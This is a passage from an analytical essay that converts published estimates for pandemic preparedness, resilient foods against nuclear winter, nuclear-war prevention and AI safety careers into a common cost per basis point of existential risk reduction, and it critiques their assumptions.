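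Another problem is that the exponent is based on data that combine biological and chemical weapons. The paper's example of a large attack is by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which used nerve gas and injured far more people than it killed. Nerve gas doesn't spread from one victim to the next, so attacks of this kind are poor evidence about a contagious virus. Small errors in the exponent also have large effects when extrapolating this far. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce the cost to about $1.9 trillion per basis point, and raising it to 0.6 would increase it to about $165 trillion.

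The curve implies that about 85% of attacks that kill at least 5 billion people would kill at least 7 billion, roughly everyone alive when Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote. They instead assume that only 10% would lead to extinction. This is sensible, since the last survivors would be the hardest to reach. But the curve might equally stop holding at a million deaths or a hundred million, in which case the true risk would be far lower.

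The extrapolation for war goes less far beyond past events, because the Second World War killed tens of millions of people and 5 billion is only about a hundred times more. Both extrapolations could also be too low because, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out, past attacks can't reflect technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons, which they regard as the main source of future risk.

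### When orders of magnitude are enough

Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their models are useful for comparing orders of magnitude, and don't claim that they are precise. Their main conclusion is that reducing extinction risk saves life-years at least 100 times more cheaply than reducing the risk of smaller attacks. Their most pessimistic figure for extinction is $1,600 per life-year, while their most favourable figure for smaller attacks is $250,000, for a disaster that kills 100,000 people once a century.

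The $250 billion cost doesn't affect this comparison, because the same programme provides both benefits. The effect sizes do differ, with 1% used for extinction risk and 20% for smaller attacks, but the 1% would have to fall to about 0.006% before the most pessimistic extinction estimate lost its advantage. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to errors in the effect size, at least for someone who counts all those future lives.

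Discounting future lives makes the results much less favorable. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the cost per life-year is $1,300 to $52,000 using the survey's baseline risks, which is still competitive with health care in rich countries. Using the pathogen-research and power-law estimates, it is at least $190,000, which is not competitive.

The defence also doesn't apply to the cost per basis point. A funder choosing between protection against pandemics and another way of reducing existential risk needs to know the actual cost, and the published estimates range from $125 billion to $1,600 trillion.

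### Cheaper and more targeted measures

Few people who wanted to prevent extinction would start by upgrading veterinary services. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves expect there are far cheaper options, and Greaves and MacAskill stress that the World Bank's programme isn't designed to prevent extinction.

One option is to strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons. In 2017 its support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Spending $77 million a year for a century would cost $7.7 billion. If that also removed 1% of the survey's 2% risk, it would cost about $3.9 billion per basis point, a thirtieth of the cost of the health programme. Nobody has shown that either the treaty spending or the health programme would remove 1% of the risk.

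Later writers have kept the 1% reduction but assumed that it costs less. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum essay, uses $25 billion for a 1% cut in biological risk. In 2022, Snyder-Beattie and Alley, in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, listed projects such as an early detection centre and judged that most of them could each reduce catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1%. If one such project cost $100 million (an invented figure) and reduced a 2% extinction risk by 1%, it would cost $50 million per basis point. That is 2,500 times cheaper than the health programme, and the difference comes entirely from the assumed cost of a 1% reduction.

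### The four-part plan of 2025

By 2025 Snyder-Beattie was running the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He told Wiblin that the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe within our lifetimes was 1% to 3%. This is close to the survey's 2% and far above the two estimates that his 2017 paper called conservative. With the old assumptions about cost and effect, his range implies $83 billion to $250 billion per basis point.

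He no longer relies mainly on health systems, however. His plan has four parts:

- reusable respirators that filter out at least 99% of particles
- clean indoor spaces, with filtered air and a vapour of propylene glycol, a common chemical that kills airborne microbes
- early detection, by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater rather than looking for known diseases
- vaccines and drugs, which would eventually end the emergency but might arrive too late to contain it

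The first two address the reason for cutting the 20% to 1%. A pathogen can be designed to evade vaccines and the immune system, but it still can't get through a good filter, so a larger effect is plausible. According to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produces Wiblin's podcast, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the plan could reduce the risk by at least half. Halving a risk of 1% to 3% would lower it by 50 to 150 basis points. This claim needs some caution because it comes from the people who designed the plan and were recruiting staff for it. A forecasting study has since estimated the effect of some safeguards on AI-enabled epidemics, but not the effect of this plan.

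The halving has no matching cost estimate. Snyder-Beattie estimated that respirators for 30 million essential workers would cost $150 million to $300 million, but respirators are only one part of the plan, so dividing their cost by 50 or 150 basis points would be meaningless. The estimate also assumes a price of $5 to $10 per respirator. *The Four Pillars*, his written version of the plan, lists current prices of about $20 to $80, which would raise the cost of the respirators to between $600 million and $2.4 billion. A follow-up list from his team, *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, adds work such as expanding food stockpiles and developing policy on mirror life.

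Even at $2.4 billion, the respirators would only have to reduce existential risk by about 0.02 basis points, or 1 part in 5,000 of a 1% risk, to match the 2017 health programme's $125 billion per basis point. They could easily be the better buy, but any advantage is difficult to estimate because the parts of the plan depend on one another. For example, workers have to take their respirators off to eat and sleep, and they may be infected then if the indoor air isn't clean.

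## Multiplying the steps from spending to survival: food supply and nuclear war

Preparing for famine after a nuclear war reduces existential risk only if a war puts enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to block the sun, the famine would otherwise damage humanity's long-term future, and somebody knows about the plan and carries it out. Nobody knows any of these probabilities well, so some analysts give each step a range rather than a single number.

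Monte Carlo simulation combines such ranges. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how widely the answer varies. An analyst can also simulate two projects together and count how often the first does better. If it does better in 90% of the draws, the analyst reports 90% confidence that it is the better project.

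### Food without sunlight

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) used this method to compare AI safety work with resilient foods, which people could produce with little or no sunlight. Examples include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for 5 to 10 years, but the world stores only about half a year's food. By one estimate the paper cites, about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would then starve.

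They ran the model with two sets of inputs. Denkenberger chose the first, partly from a survey of researchers, and Sandberg chose the second. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with the approximate mean in brackets.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.006–2% (0.6%) | 0.02–1.5% (0.5%) |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 5–50 (20) | 30–150 (75) |
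| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a war | 1–90% (42%) | 5–10% (7%) |
| Share of that loss the programme averts | 3–90% (30%) | 10–50% (20%) |
| Share of the benefit lost because a backup plan makes war likelier or worse | 1–10% (4%) | 0.1–1% (0.4%) |
| Cost | $26–190 million ($80 million) | $10–100 million ($40 million) |

The table has no separate row for the chance that anyone knows about the plan and uses it, so survey respondents had to allow for that chance when they estimated the share of the loss averted.

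Multiplying the means gives a rough version of the survey calculation:

*0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30 × 0.96 = 0.0145*

The programme preserves about 1.45% of humanity's potential, or 145 basis points, at a cost of about $550,000 per basis point. Sandberg's mean estimates give 52 basis points at about $760,000 each. This conversion treats the certain loss of 1% of humanity's potential as equivalent to a 1% chance of losing all of it, although only the second is an existential risk in the usual sense.

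The full model also includes smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10%, such as a regional nuclear war or simultaneous crop failures on several continents. Including them roughly doubles the estimated benefit in the survey version but adds only about 1% in Sandberg's. Converted to the common unit, the published results range from $50,000 to $50 million per basis point in the survey version and from $125,000 to $3.3 million in Sandberg's.

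Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the value of further spending on AI safety after the field had received $3 billion. Averaged over the whole programme, resilient foods were more cost-effective than this spending with 92% confidence in the survey version and 97% in Sandberg's. Confidence was 84% and 93% for the 100 millionth dollar, and 98% and 99% for the next dollar.

The difference between the next dollar and the 100 millionth comes from assuming logarithmic returns, which make the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to the total already spent. Less than $1 million had gone directly into resilient foods for catastrophes by then, so the next dollar was worth about 100 times as much as the 100 millionth. The 98% and 99% therefore become less relevant as spending grows.

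Two related papers applied similar methods. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food to address agricultural catastrophes globally* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2016) estimated lives saved rather than reductions in existential risk. It found that preparation would cost at most $400 per life saved and that, with training added, it would save 1 million to 300 million lives in expectation. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues) considered catastrophes that disable industry. It reported only 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on preparation would be more cost-effective than AI safety work.

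### Where the inputs came from

The programme being assessed is run by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that researches resilient foods. Denkenberger co-founded it, and his co-author Ross Tieman also worked there. ALLFED also ran the survey, which asked 32 researchers and got eight replies, four of them from its own affiliates. Two of the respondents were also authors of the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues disclose this and say that it probably biases the results in favour of resilient foods. They also concede that asking for the "percent mitigation" assumes that the programme helps.

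The survey's answers look too high compared with other figures. On average, respondents estimated that a 10% food shock would reduce humanity's potential by 13%. The survey's example of such a shock was the eruption that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. It's hard to believe that a comparable shock would do so much permanent damage, though a modern food crisis could start a nuclear war.

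The averages also conflict with another part of the same paper. With yearly chances of 3% for a 10% shock and 0.6% for full-scale war, humanity would on average lose about 0.64% of its potential to food catastrophes each year, or nearly half of it over a century. In the AI part of the model, existential risk from all causes over the next century is 16%. Some of the lost potential would come from events short of an existential catastrophe, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

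Ord's figures imply that only about 2% of full-scale wars would end in existential catastrophe. Replacing the survey's 42% loss with 2% reduces the benefit from averting war-related losses to 7 basis points and raises the cost to about $12 million per basis point.

### Outside estimates

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, put his own inputs into an earlier version of the model. ALLFED had reported about 95% confidence that the next dollar was better spent on resilient foods than on AI safety, and 60% for the 100 millionth dollar. His inputs gave 50% and 15%, although he thought the 15% was too low. He disagreed strongly with ALLFED about the risk of cost overruns and how much its work would achieve in a disaster. He still considered the case for an organisation in this area relatively solid, because it held up reasonably well under his much less favourable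 inputs.

Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, a quick investigation that Marie Buhl wrote in 2022, produced a new estimate for large trials of resilient foods. She spent 15 to 20 hours on it, some of them after getting comments from ALLFED staff. Her main inputs were:

- an existential risk from nuclear war of about 0.18% this century
- a 15% to 60% chance that the trials lead governments or philanthropists to have strong food plans
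- a 5% to 30% reduction in the existential risk from a nuclear winter if they do
- a cost of $10 million to $100 million

Her result was about $260 million per basis point, with a rough 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The software gave a different answer each time she ran it, and sometimes a negative one, so she discarded the negative results and took the median of 11 runs. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of her ranges gives 0.66 basis points for $32 million, or about $48 million per basis point. The published figure is higher, probably because averaging a ratio gives great weight to draws where the reduction is close to zero.

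Buhl found ALLFED about 100 times more optimistic than she was. Most of the difference comes from estimates of the damage a war would do. She put the chance that a full-scale war leads to existential catastrophe at 0.12% to 2%, while the survey version uses a loss of 1% to 90%. The midpoints of these ranges differ by a factor of about 19. She also thought ALLFED was two to five times more optimistic about what such projects achieve, and she left out the 10% shocks that double the benefit in the survey version. Together, these differences can account for the factor of 100.

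The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had three specialists evaluate the 2022 paper, and Reinstein (2023) published extracts in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, praised the paper's potential importance but thought it premature to move money away from AI safety because of it. He wanted a comparison with doing nothing, since soaring food prices would give companies a strong incentive to develop resilient foods anyway. Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement, pointed out that the paper varied the model's inputs but not its structure. This is a serious gap, because randomly varying the inputs cannot reveal a step that the model leaves out.

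### Removing a branch from a fault tree

Prevention is the other way to reduce the risk from nuclear war. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describes how engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened by analysing the sequences of events that could cause them. One of their tools is the fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the combinations of events behind it. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins alternatives, and the analyst adds their rates:

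*yearly rate of disaster = sum over all branches of (yearly rate of trigger × probability of each further condition)*

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) builds such a tree for wars in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. In the American system, officers hold a first conference when one type of sensor raises an alarm. They held 43 to 255 of these a year between 1977 and 1983. If a second type of sensor confirms the alarm, they hold a more serious conference, which happened at most twice a year. A convincing enough threat then goes to the president. No false alarm is known to have got that far in the United States, but in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket led Russia's leaders to consider a nuclear response.

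The tree's main branches are false alarms in calm periods, false alarms during a crisis, and terrorist attacks that look like a missile strike. Barrett and colleagues drew the inputs 10,000 times and got a mean chance of inadvertent war of 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. They then changed parts of the tree and ran it again.

| Change to the model | Median yearly chance of inadvertent war |
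|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% |
| Both countries do so | 0.5% |
| One country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.5% |
| Both countries do so | 0.3% |
| Neither country would ever launch outside a crisis | 0.3% |

The last row removes an entire branch, which lowers the mean annual chance of war from about 2% to 1%, a drop of 100 basis points. If 2% of such wars led to existential catastrophe, as Ord's figures imply, existential risk would fall by 2 basis points a year. Barrett and colleagues didn't estimate costs, but a policy that achieved this for a hypothetical $100 million a year would cost $50 million per basis point.

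The model assumes that a false alarm is harmless if it occurs while a country's forces are on lowered alert, and it follows almost directly that lowering both countries' alert levels half the time removes about half the risk. Moving submarines reduces the risk by giving leaders more time to resolve an alarm, since a missile fired from just off the coast may leave them none. The model assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it remains unresolved is *e^(−w/y)*, where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time needed. If *y* were 5 minutes, 10 more minutes would cut that chance by 86%.

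Barrett and colleagues use American false-alarm data from 1977 to 1983, assuming that those rates still apply and that Russia's system works in much the same way. The survey version of the resilient-foods model takes its chance of war from their results but adjusts it for 47 years without an inadvertent war, which lowers the mean from about 2% to 0.8% a year. This adjustment may be too large, because Barrett and colleagues had already used the absence of past launches to estimate how likely leaders are to launch, so some of the evidence is counted twice. With a mean of 0.8%, halving the chance of war would lower existential risk by only about 0.8 basis points a year.

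### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Barrett and colleagues mostly treat their inputs as uncorrelated, though they acknowledge that terrorists might deliberately strike during a crisis. On their average inputs, the United States and Russia are in a crisis only about 0.16% of the time, so a terrorist attack in the model very rarely coincides with one. Terrorists who waited for a crisis could make that overlap hundreds of times more likely. Even then, ordinary false alarms would remain the larger danger in the model.

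Ignoring dependence between the steps can make an estimate too high or too low. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all nuclear wars are moderate and half are severe. A food plan works only if leaders know about it, agree to use it and have working factories.

| | Moderate war | Severe war | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each of the three steps succeeds | 80% | 20% | 50% |
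| Chance that all three succeed | 51.2% | 0.8% | 26% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost without the plan | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Share of humanity's potential the plan saves | 1.02% | 0.14% | 0.58% |

Multiplying the averages for each step gives 50% × 50% × 50%, or 12.5%. The true chance that the plan works is 26%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. But multiplying 26% by the average loss of 10% overestimates how much of humanity's potential the plan saves. It gives 2.6%, more than four times the true 0.58%, because the plan usually works in the wars where it matters least.

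A Monte Carlo simulation doesn't fix this if it draws each input independently. The analyst has to draw the severity of the war first, then draw the other inputs from ranges that suit that severity.

Dependence between the inputs also affects the stated confidence in the result. Suppose three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of 10. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about 54 at the same level of confidence. If all three inputs come from the same over-optimistic person, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. This weakens one of Denkenberger and colleagues' arguments that their result is robust. They found that three inputs in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, had to move to their pessimistic ends before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. That would be a big coincidence if the errors were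 unrelated, but much less of one if the same people were too optimistic about all of the inputs.

They also model nuclear war and AI separately, though they concede that each would affect the other. For example, a war might prevent anyone from building advanced AI, and advanced AI might make stored food plans obsolete.

### Long chains and missing routes

Splitting a route to success into many steps can make the estimated chance of success far too low. Suppose there are eight steps, and each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all eight succeed is 43%. Someone who considers each step in isolation might reasonably say 70%, because that figure includes cases where earlier steps failed, and a government that ignores the first warning will probably ignore the others too. Multiplying eight of those estimates gives 6%, which is too low by a factor of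 seven.

A chain also covers only one route. Rethink Priorities modelled the route through nuclear winter and left out several others, such as a widespread crop disease or a pandemic that keeps farm workers at home. Buhl therefore expected her estimate of the benefit to be slightly too low.

Denkenberger and colleagues had a similar problem. An early version of their model considered only whether civilisation would collapse and fail to recover. They later realised that a war could also damage the future in other ways, for instance by leaving the survivors with worse values, so they asked respondents to estimate the total loss instead. This estimate includes every kind of damage, but it replaces a chain of small guesses with one very large guess. It also makes it easy to overlook a step that must go right, which has the same effect as assuming that the step is certain to succeed.

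NunoSempere finds ALLFED's research hard to model because its value in a crisis depends on people listening and somebody else putting its ideas into practice. For AI safety, he prefers to estimate the effect of the whole field and divide it among the people in it, because multiplying the small chances that one researcher makes a difference gives a number he finds too small to judge.

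## Dividing a field's total effect: AI safety work

AI safety is the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. A top-down estimate starts with a guess at how much the whole field lowers existential risk, and then divides that total by the number of people in it:

*reduction per person = total reduction ÷ number of people*

Dividing the field's total spending by the same reduction gives the cost per basis point. Suppose 1,000 people cost $100,000 each a year for five years, and their work lowers the risk by 10 basis points (all invented figures). Each person then averts one microdoom on average, and each basis point costs $50 million.

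These figures are averages. To get the marginal effect of one more person, some of the estimates below add a curve relating the field's size to what it achieves.

### The microdoom models

The essay that estimated 49 microdooms per additional career has three models, and all of them assume that existential risk from AI is above 20%. The 49 comes from a model with logarithmic returns, in which every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. It assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points compared with having almost nobody. If 350 people already work in the field, the next one adds

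*20% × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) = 0.0000496*

or just over 49 microdooms, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The current size of the field affects this estimate much more than the ideal size does. If the field already has 2,500 people, the next person averts only about 7 microdooms, compared with 49 in the original estimate. Raising the ideal size from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the original estimate to 35.

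The curve also implies that the first 350 people had already lowered existential risk by about 10 percentage points, more than half of what 100,000 people would achieve. That is an average of 291 microdooms each, nearly six times the 49 estimated for the next person. If it seems doubtful that such a small field had already done so much, the estimate of 49 is doubtful too, because it comes from the same curve.

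In the second model, the 350 people have lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the reduction. The mean is 10% ÷ 350, or 286 microdooms per person. The median is 31, and even a worker at the 90th percentile averts only 269. A newcomer who can't predict where they will fall in this distribution should use the mean, while someone with good reason to expect ordinary results should use a figure closer to 31. But the 286 is an average over people already in the field. That is the main reason it is larger than the 49, since the logarithmic model has almost the same average.

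The last model is linear. It assumes that growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower existential risk by another 10 percentage points, with each newcomer contributing equally to the reduction. Dividing 10 percentage points by 9,650 newcomers gives about 10 microdooms per person.

The essay doesn't include costs. If each person costs $500,000 ($100,000 a year for five years), the logarithmic model implies about $1 million per basis point and the linear model about $5 million. A forty-year career at the same salary would cost eight times as much. None of the models accounts for whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

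### Why returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that this curve is a good first approximation for any field with many separate problems. He assumes that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that hard ones are on average no more valuable than easy ones. Suppose ten problems take a month each, ten more take ten months each, and another ten take a hundred months each. If people start with the easiest, each batch brings the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore brings about the same amount of progress, and each doubling brings a smaller amount that is also roughly constant.

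Other fields provide some evidence that returns are logarithmic. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. American drug approvals show a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear whether the exhaustion of easy problems is the whole explanation.

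He expects the rule to fail near the beginning and end of a field. One study he cites found a logarithmic curve in mature fields but a square-root curve in young ones, using the number of leading contributors as a rough measure of progress. AI safety is arguably still young. If 100,000 people would achieve the same 20-point reduction along a square-root curve, the 351st person averts 17 microdooms instead of 49, because the first 350 people account for only 1.2 percentage points. With 2,500 people in the field, the next person averts 6 microdooms on the square-root curve and 7 on the logarithmic one.

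Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others. Some people think success in AI safety depends on a single breakthrough. He argues that the expected benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty is often still roughly logarithmic, so depending on one breakthrough wouldn't necessarily change the estimate for the next researcher, even though most researchers would turn out to have contributed nothing.

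### How many people to divide by

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the most recent full count, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The technical side has been growing by about 21% a year. With 1,100 people already working in the field, the logarithmic microdoom model gives 16 microdooms for the next career, a third of the original estimate.

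The count covers people at organisations known for AI safety. One reader, an academic working on technical safety, thought it missed many people at universities and Chinese institutes. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought only about a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on relevant topics.

Safety staff at AI companies are especially hard to count. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a 2026 estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 119 at Anthropic, where the 2025 count had listed 40. xAI didn't respond, and the other three companies said the estimate was too low but declined to give their own figures. Glass.ai also defined safety staff broadly, including people who protect users' mental health,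 whose work may have little effect on extinction risk.

The people counted should be the same people whose work produced the total effect. If the total includes the effect of a technique invented by academics outside the count, dividing by 1,100 gives the people counted too much credit.

### NunoSempere's community model

NunoSempere published his version of the calculation in July 2026, but had worked it out years earlier for SoGive, a charity evaluator. It has four inputs:

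- a reduction in existential risk of 0.01% to 2% from the whole AI safety community
- a community of 300 to 10,000 people
- a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year
- an average career so far of 3 to 7 years

He multiplies the last three inputs to get total spending, then divides it by the reduction. This gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. The range would run from about $315,000 to $10.5 billion if every input took its most or least favourable value, but a simulation rarely draws four extreme values at once.

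Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated reduction in risk, whose upper end is 200 times its lower end. NunoSempere explains this range briefly. He thinks the effect is above 0.01% because it is "not completely insignificant", is sure it is below 5%, and uses 2% as a reasonable upper bound. His range for the size of the community spans a factor of 33. He starts from a 2022 estimate of 100 to 800 full-time equivalents and allows for later growth and for relevant research that goes by another name.

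SoGive suspects that the reduction in risk could be larger, the community smaller and careers much shorter than he assumes, all of which would lower the cost of reducing risk by one basis point. It also suspects that each person costs more, which would raise it.

NunoSempere assigns a new entrant a proportional share of the field's total effect, so his model estimates an average effect. Under the logarithmic microdoom model, the next person in a field of 1,000 to 2,000 people would add only about a seventh of the average, so a basis point of risk reduction would cost about seven times as much. He argues that MATS probably recruits people who are at least as effective as the community average, which might offset some of the difference. He counts only the benefits of safety work, although he thinks the community may also have done harm.

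### Two estimates from April 2026

A calculation posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, which took its author a couple of hours, shows how much the estimate depends on the guess about the field's total effect. The low case assumes that 10,000 researchers working for 20 years would have a 1% chance of lowering extinction risk by 1%. The middle case assumes that 2,500 researchers working for five years would have a 50% chance of lowering it by 5%.

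*low: 1% × 1% ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 microdooms per researcher*

*middle: 50% × 5% ÷ 2,500 = 10 microdooms per researcher*

The two cases differ by a factor of 1,000. The field's assumed effect accounts for a factor of 250, and the field's size for only a factor of 4. At $100,000 a year, the low case implies a cost of $20 billion per basis point and the middle case $5 million.

The calculation treats the 1% and 5% as absolute reductions. If they were relative reductions in a baseline risk of 10%, both results would be a tenth as large. The original wording, a "decrease" or "reduction" in risk, could mean either.

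Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to find a floor for the value of a safety career. He was a first-year university student choosing between AI safety and earning money to donate. His calculator estimates the marginal effect using the following default inputs:

- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a relative risk reduction of 5% for each doubling of the field's cumulative research
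- 1.7 quality-adjusted years of work, added to a field total of about 15,000
- a 30% chance that the work would not have happened anyway

The 1.7 years come from a career of 3.6 years, which he assumes would end when AI matches human abilities in general. He counts a beginner's first two years at 30% of average productivity and the rest at 70%, based on a study of Norwegian academics. Multiplying the inputs gives

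*0.75% × 5% × log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000) × 30% = 0.018 microdooms*

Hazem's published estimate is that the whole career would do as much good as donating $13.6 million to GiveWell, an evaluator of global health charities. After allowing for the chance that AI will soon make such donations less useful, he arrives at about $5 million a year. Dividing the $13.6 million by his $4,000 per life, and then by his 90 billion people at stake, gives 0.038 microdooms, about twice what the listed inputs give. Both figures are far below the microdoom essay's 49.

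Hazem wrongly attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026 a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, and that even its most optimistic member's forecast was higher than 0.75%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and thinks he probably didn't check the number. He added a correction but left the article as it was, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

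Using 25% makes the benefit 33 times larger, or about 1.3 microdooms based on the published total. The original figure could still be reasonable, since it lies between two estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 that Hazem cites from a forecasting tournament, 0.38% from forecasters with strong records and 3% from domain experts.

The figure of 5% per doubling has even less support. It comes from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10% to illustrate how to distribute the field's possible effect over successive doublings. Hazem says that nobody has measured the figure.

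The table below converts these estimates to the common unit. All the costs except NunoSempere's are based on $100,000 per person per year, over 3.6 years for Hazem's, 20 years for the low LessWrong case and five years for the rest.

| Estimate | Person described | Microdooms averted | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microdoom essay: logarithmic, 350 people | Next | 49 | $1 million |
| Same curve, 1,100 people | Next | 16 | $3 million |
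| Same curve, 2,500 people | Next | 7 | $7 million |
| Microdoom essay: skewed, mean | Average | 286 | $175,000 |
| Microdoom essay: skewed, median | Typical | 31 | $1.6 million |
| Microdoom essay: linear | Next | 10 | $5 million |
| NunoSempere | Average | 0.01–67 (extremes of the inputs) | $1.8 million–$1.25 billion |
| LessWrong, low case | Average | 0.01 | $20 billion |
| LessWrong, middle case | Average | 10 | $5 million |
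| Hazem: 0.75% risk | Next | 0.04 | $950 million |
| Hazem: 25% risk | Next | 1.3 | $28 million |

### Programmes that recruit researchers

Much of the money for AI safety goes into training people and persuading them to enter the field. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models to compare such programmes. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work today by an average machine learning scientist on adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool). Work on a topic the Center considers ten times as relevant counts ten times as much.

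*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then do research from year 2 to year 60. The programme moves them from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness, so each produces 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs. The ten students together produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

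The full model adjusts for each student's career prospects, ability, choice of topic and productivity, and for the chance that they leave the field. It also discounts research by 20% for each year it lies in the future, on the grounds that early researchers have more influence over a growing field. For a scheme that pays undergraduates to do research, the estimate rises from 560 to 18,000 QARYs per million dollars after the adjustments for career prospects, ability and topics. It then drops to 340 after those for productivity, leaving the field and the yearly discount.

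| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Online-era summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

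The inputs come from surveys of practitioners and the judgement of the Center's staff, and many are guesses made after "a short moment of thought". The results for Atlas are especially tentative because the modellers hadn't discussed the inputs with its main organisers. The student group ranks first at very high discount rates, because its PhD students start doing research soon, but ties for last at very low ones.

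A QARY is easier to estimate than a basis point because people can at least observe how many participants become researchers and what they work on. People can compare these programmes with each other without knowing how much the whole field lowers existential risk, but they need to know that to compare them with a pandemic programme, because they have to decide how many microdooms a QARY averts.

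For example, if a year of the talented scientist's work averts 2 microdooms, the annual rate in the middle LessWrong case, then each QARY averts about 0.024 microdooms, because the model counts that year as 84 QARYs. The student group would then cost about $30 million per basis point. At the annual rate in the low LessWrong case, it would cost about $120 billion per basis point.

### Why nobody can observe the total

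The field's total effect is the difference between the current risk and what the risk would be if nobody had worked on AI safety. Neither can be observed. Even estimates of the current risk range from the tournament forecasters' 0.38% to Samotsvety's 25%, though the first is for extinction and the second for catastrophe.

The current risk limits how much future work can achieve. If the tournament forecasters are right that it is 0.38%, only 3,800 microdooms remain, and under the logarithmic microdoom model, fewer than 90 additional careers would eliminate them all. In that case, the model can't be right about the next few hundred people.

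Cotton-Barratt shows how an analyst could calibrate such a curve in a field with measurable results. Suppose spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase in resources then corresponds to about 0.6 months of healthy life, if research caused the improvement. AI safety has growing budgets and headcounts but no comparable measure of progress. Analysts can count papers and researchers, but they don't know how many it takes to reduce risk by one basis point.

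A good safety record wouldn't show how much safety work reduces risk either. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. According to the commentator Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the review questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk is low. However, the risk may be low because the models aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safety work.

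If today's AI models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, most of their current safety would exist even without safeguards or alignment training (training meant to give models the goals their developers intend). An analyst who credited safety researchers with all of today's low risk would therefore greatly overestimate their effect so far. But methods that make little difference now could matter much more once models are capable of causing a catastrophe.

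## Asking forecasters what a policy would change

An analyst can compare two conditional forecasts of existential risk, one with the policy and one without, instead of modelling each step between the policy and survival. The difference between the forecasts can be very different from the policy's effect, even if both forecasts are accurate.

### When the difference isn't the effect

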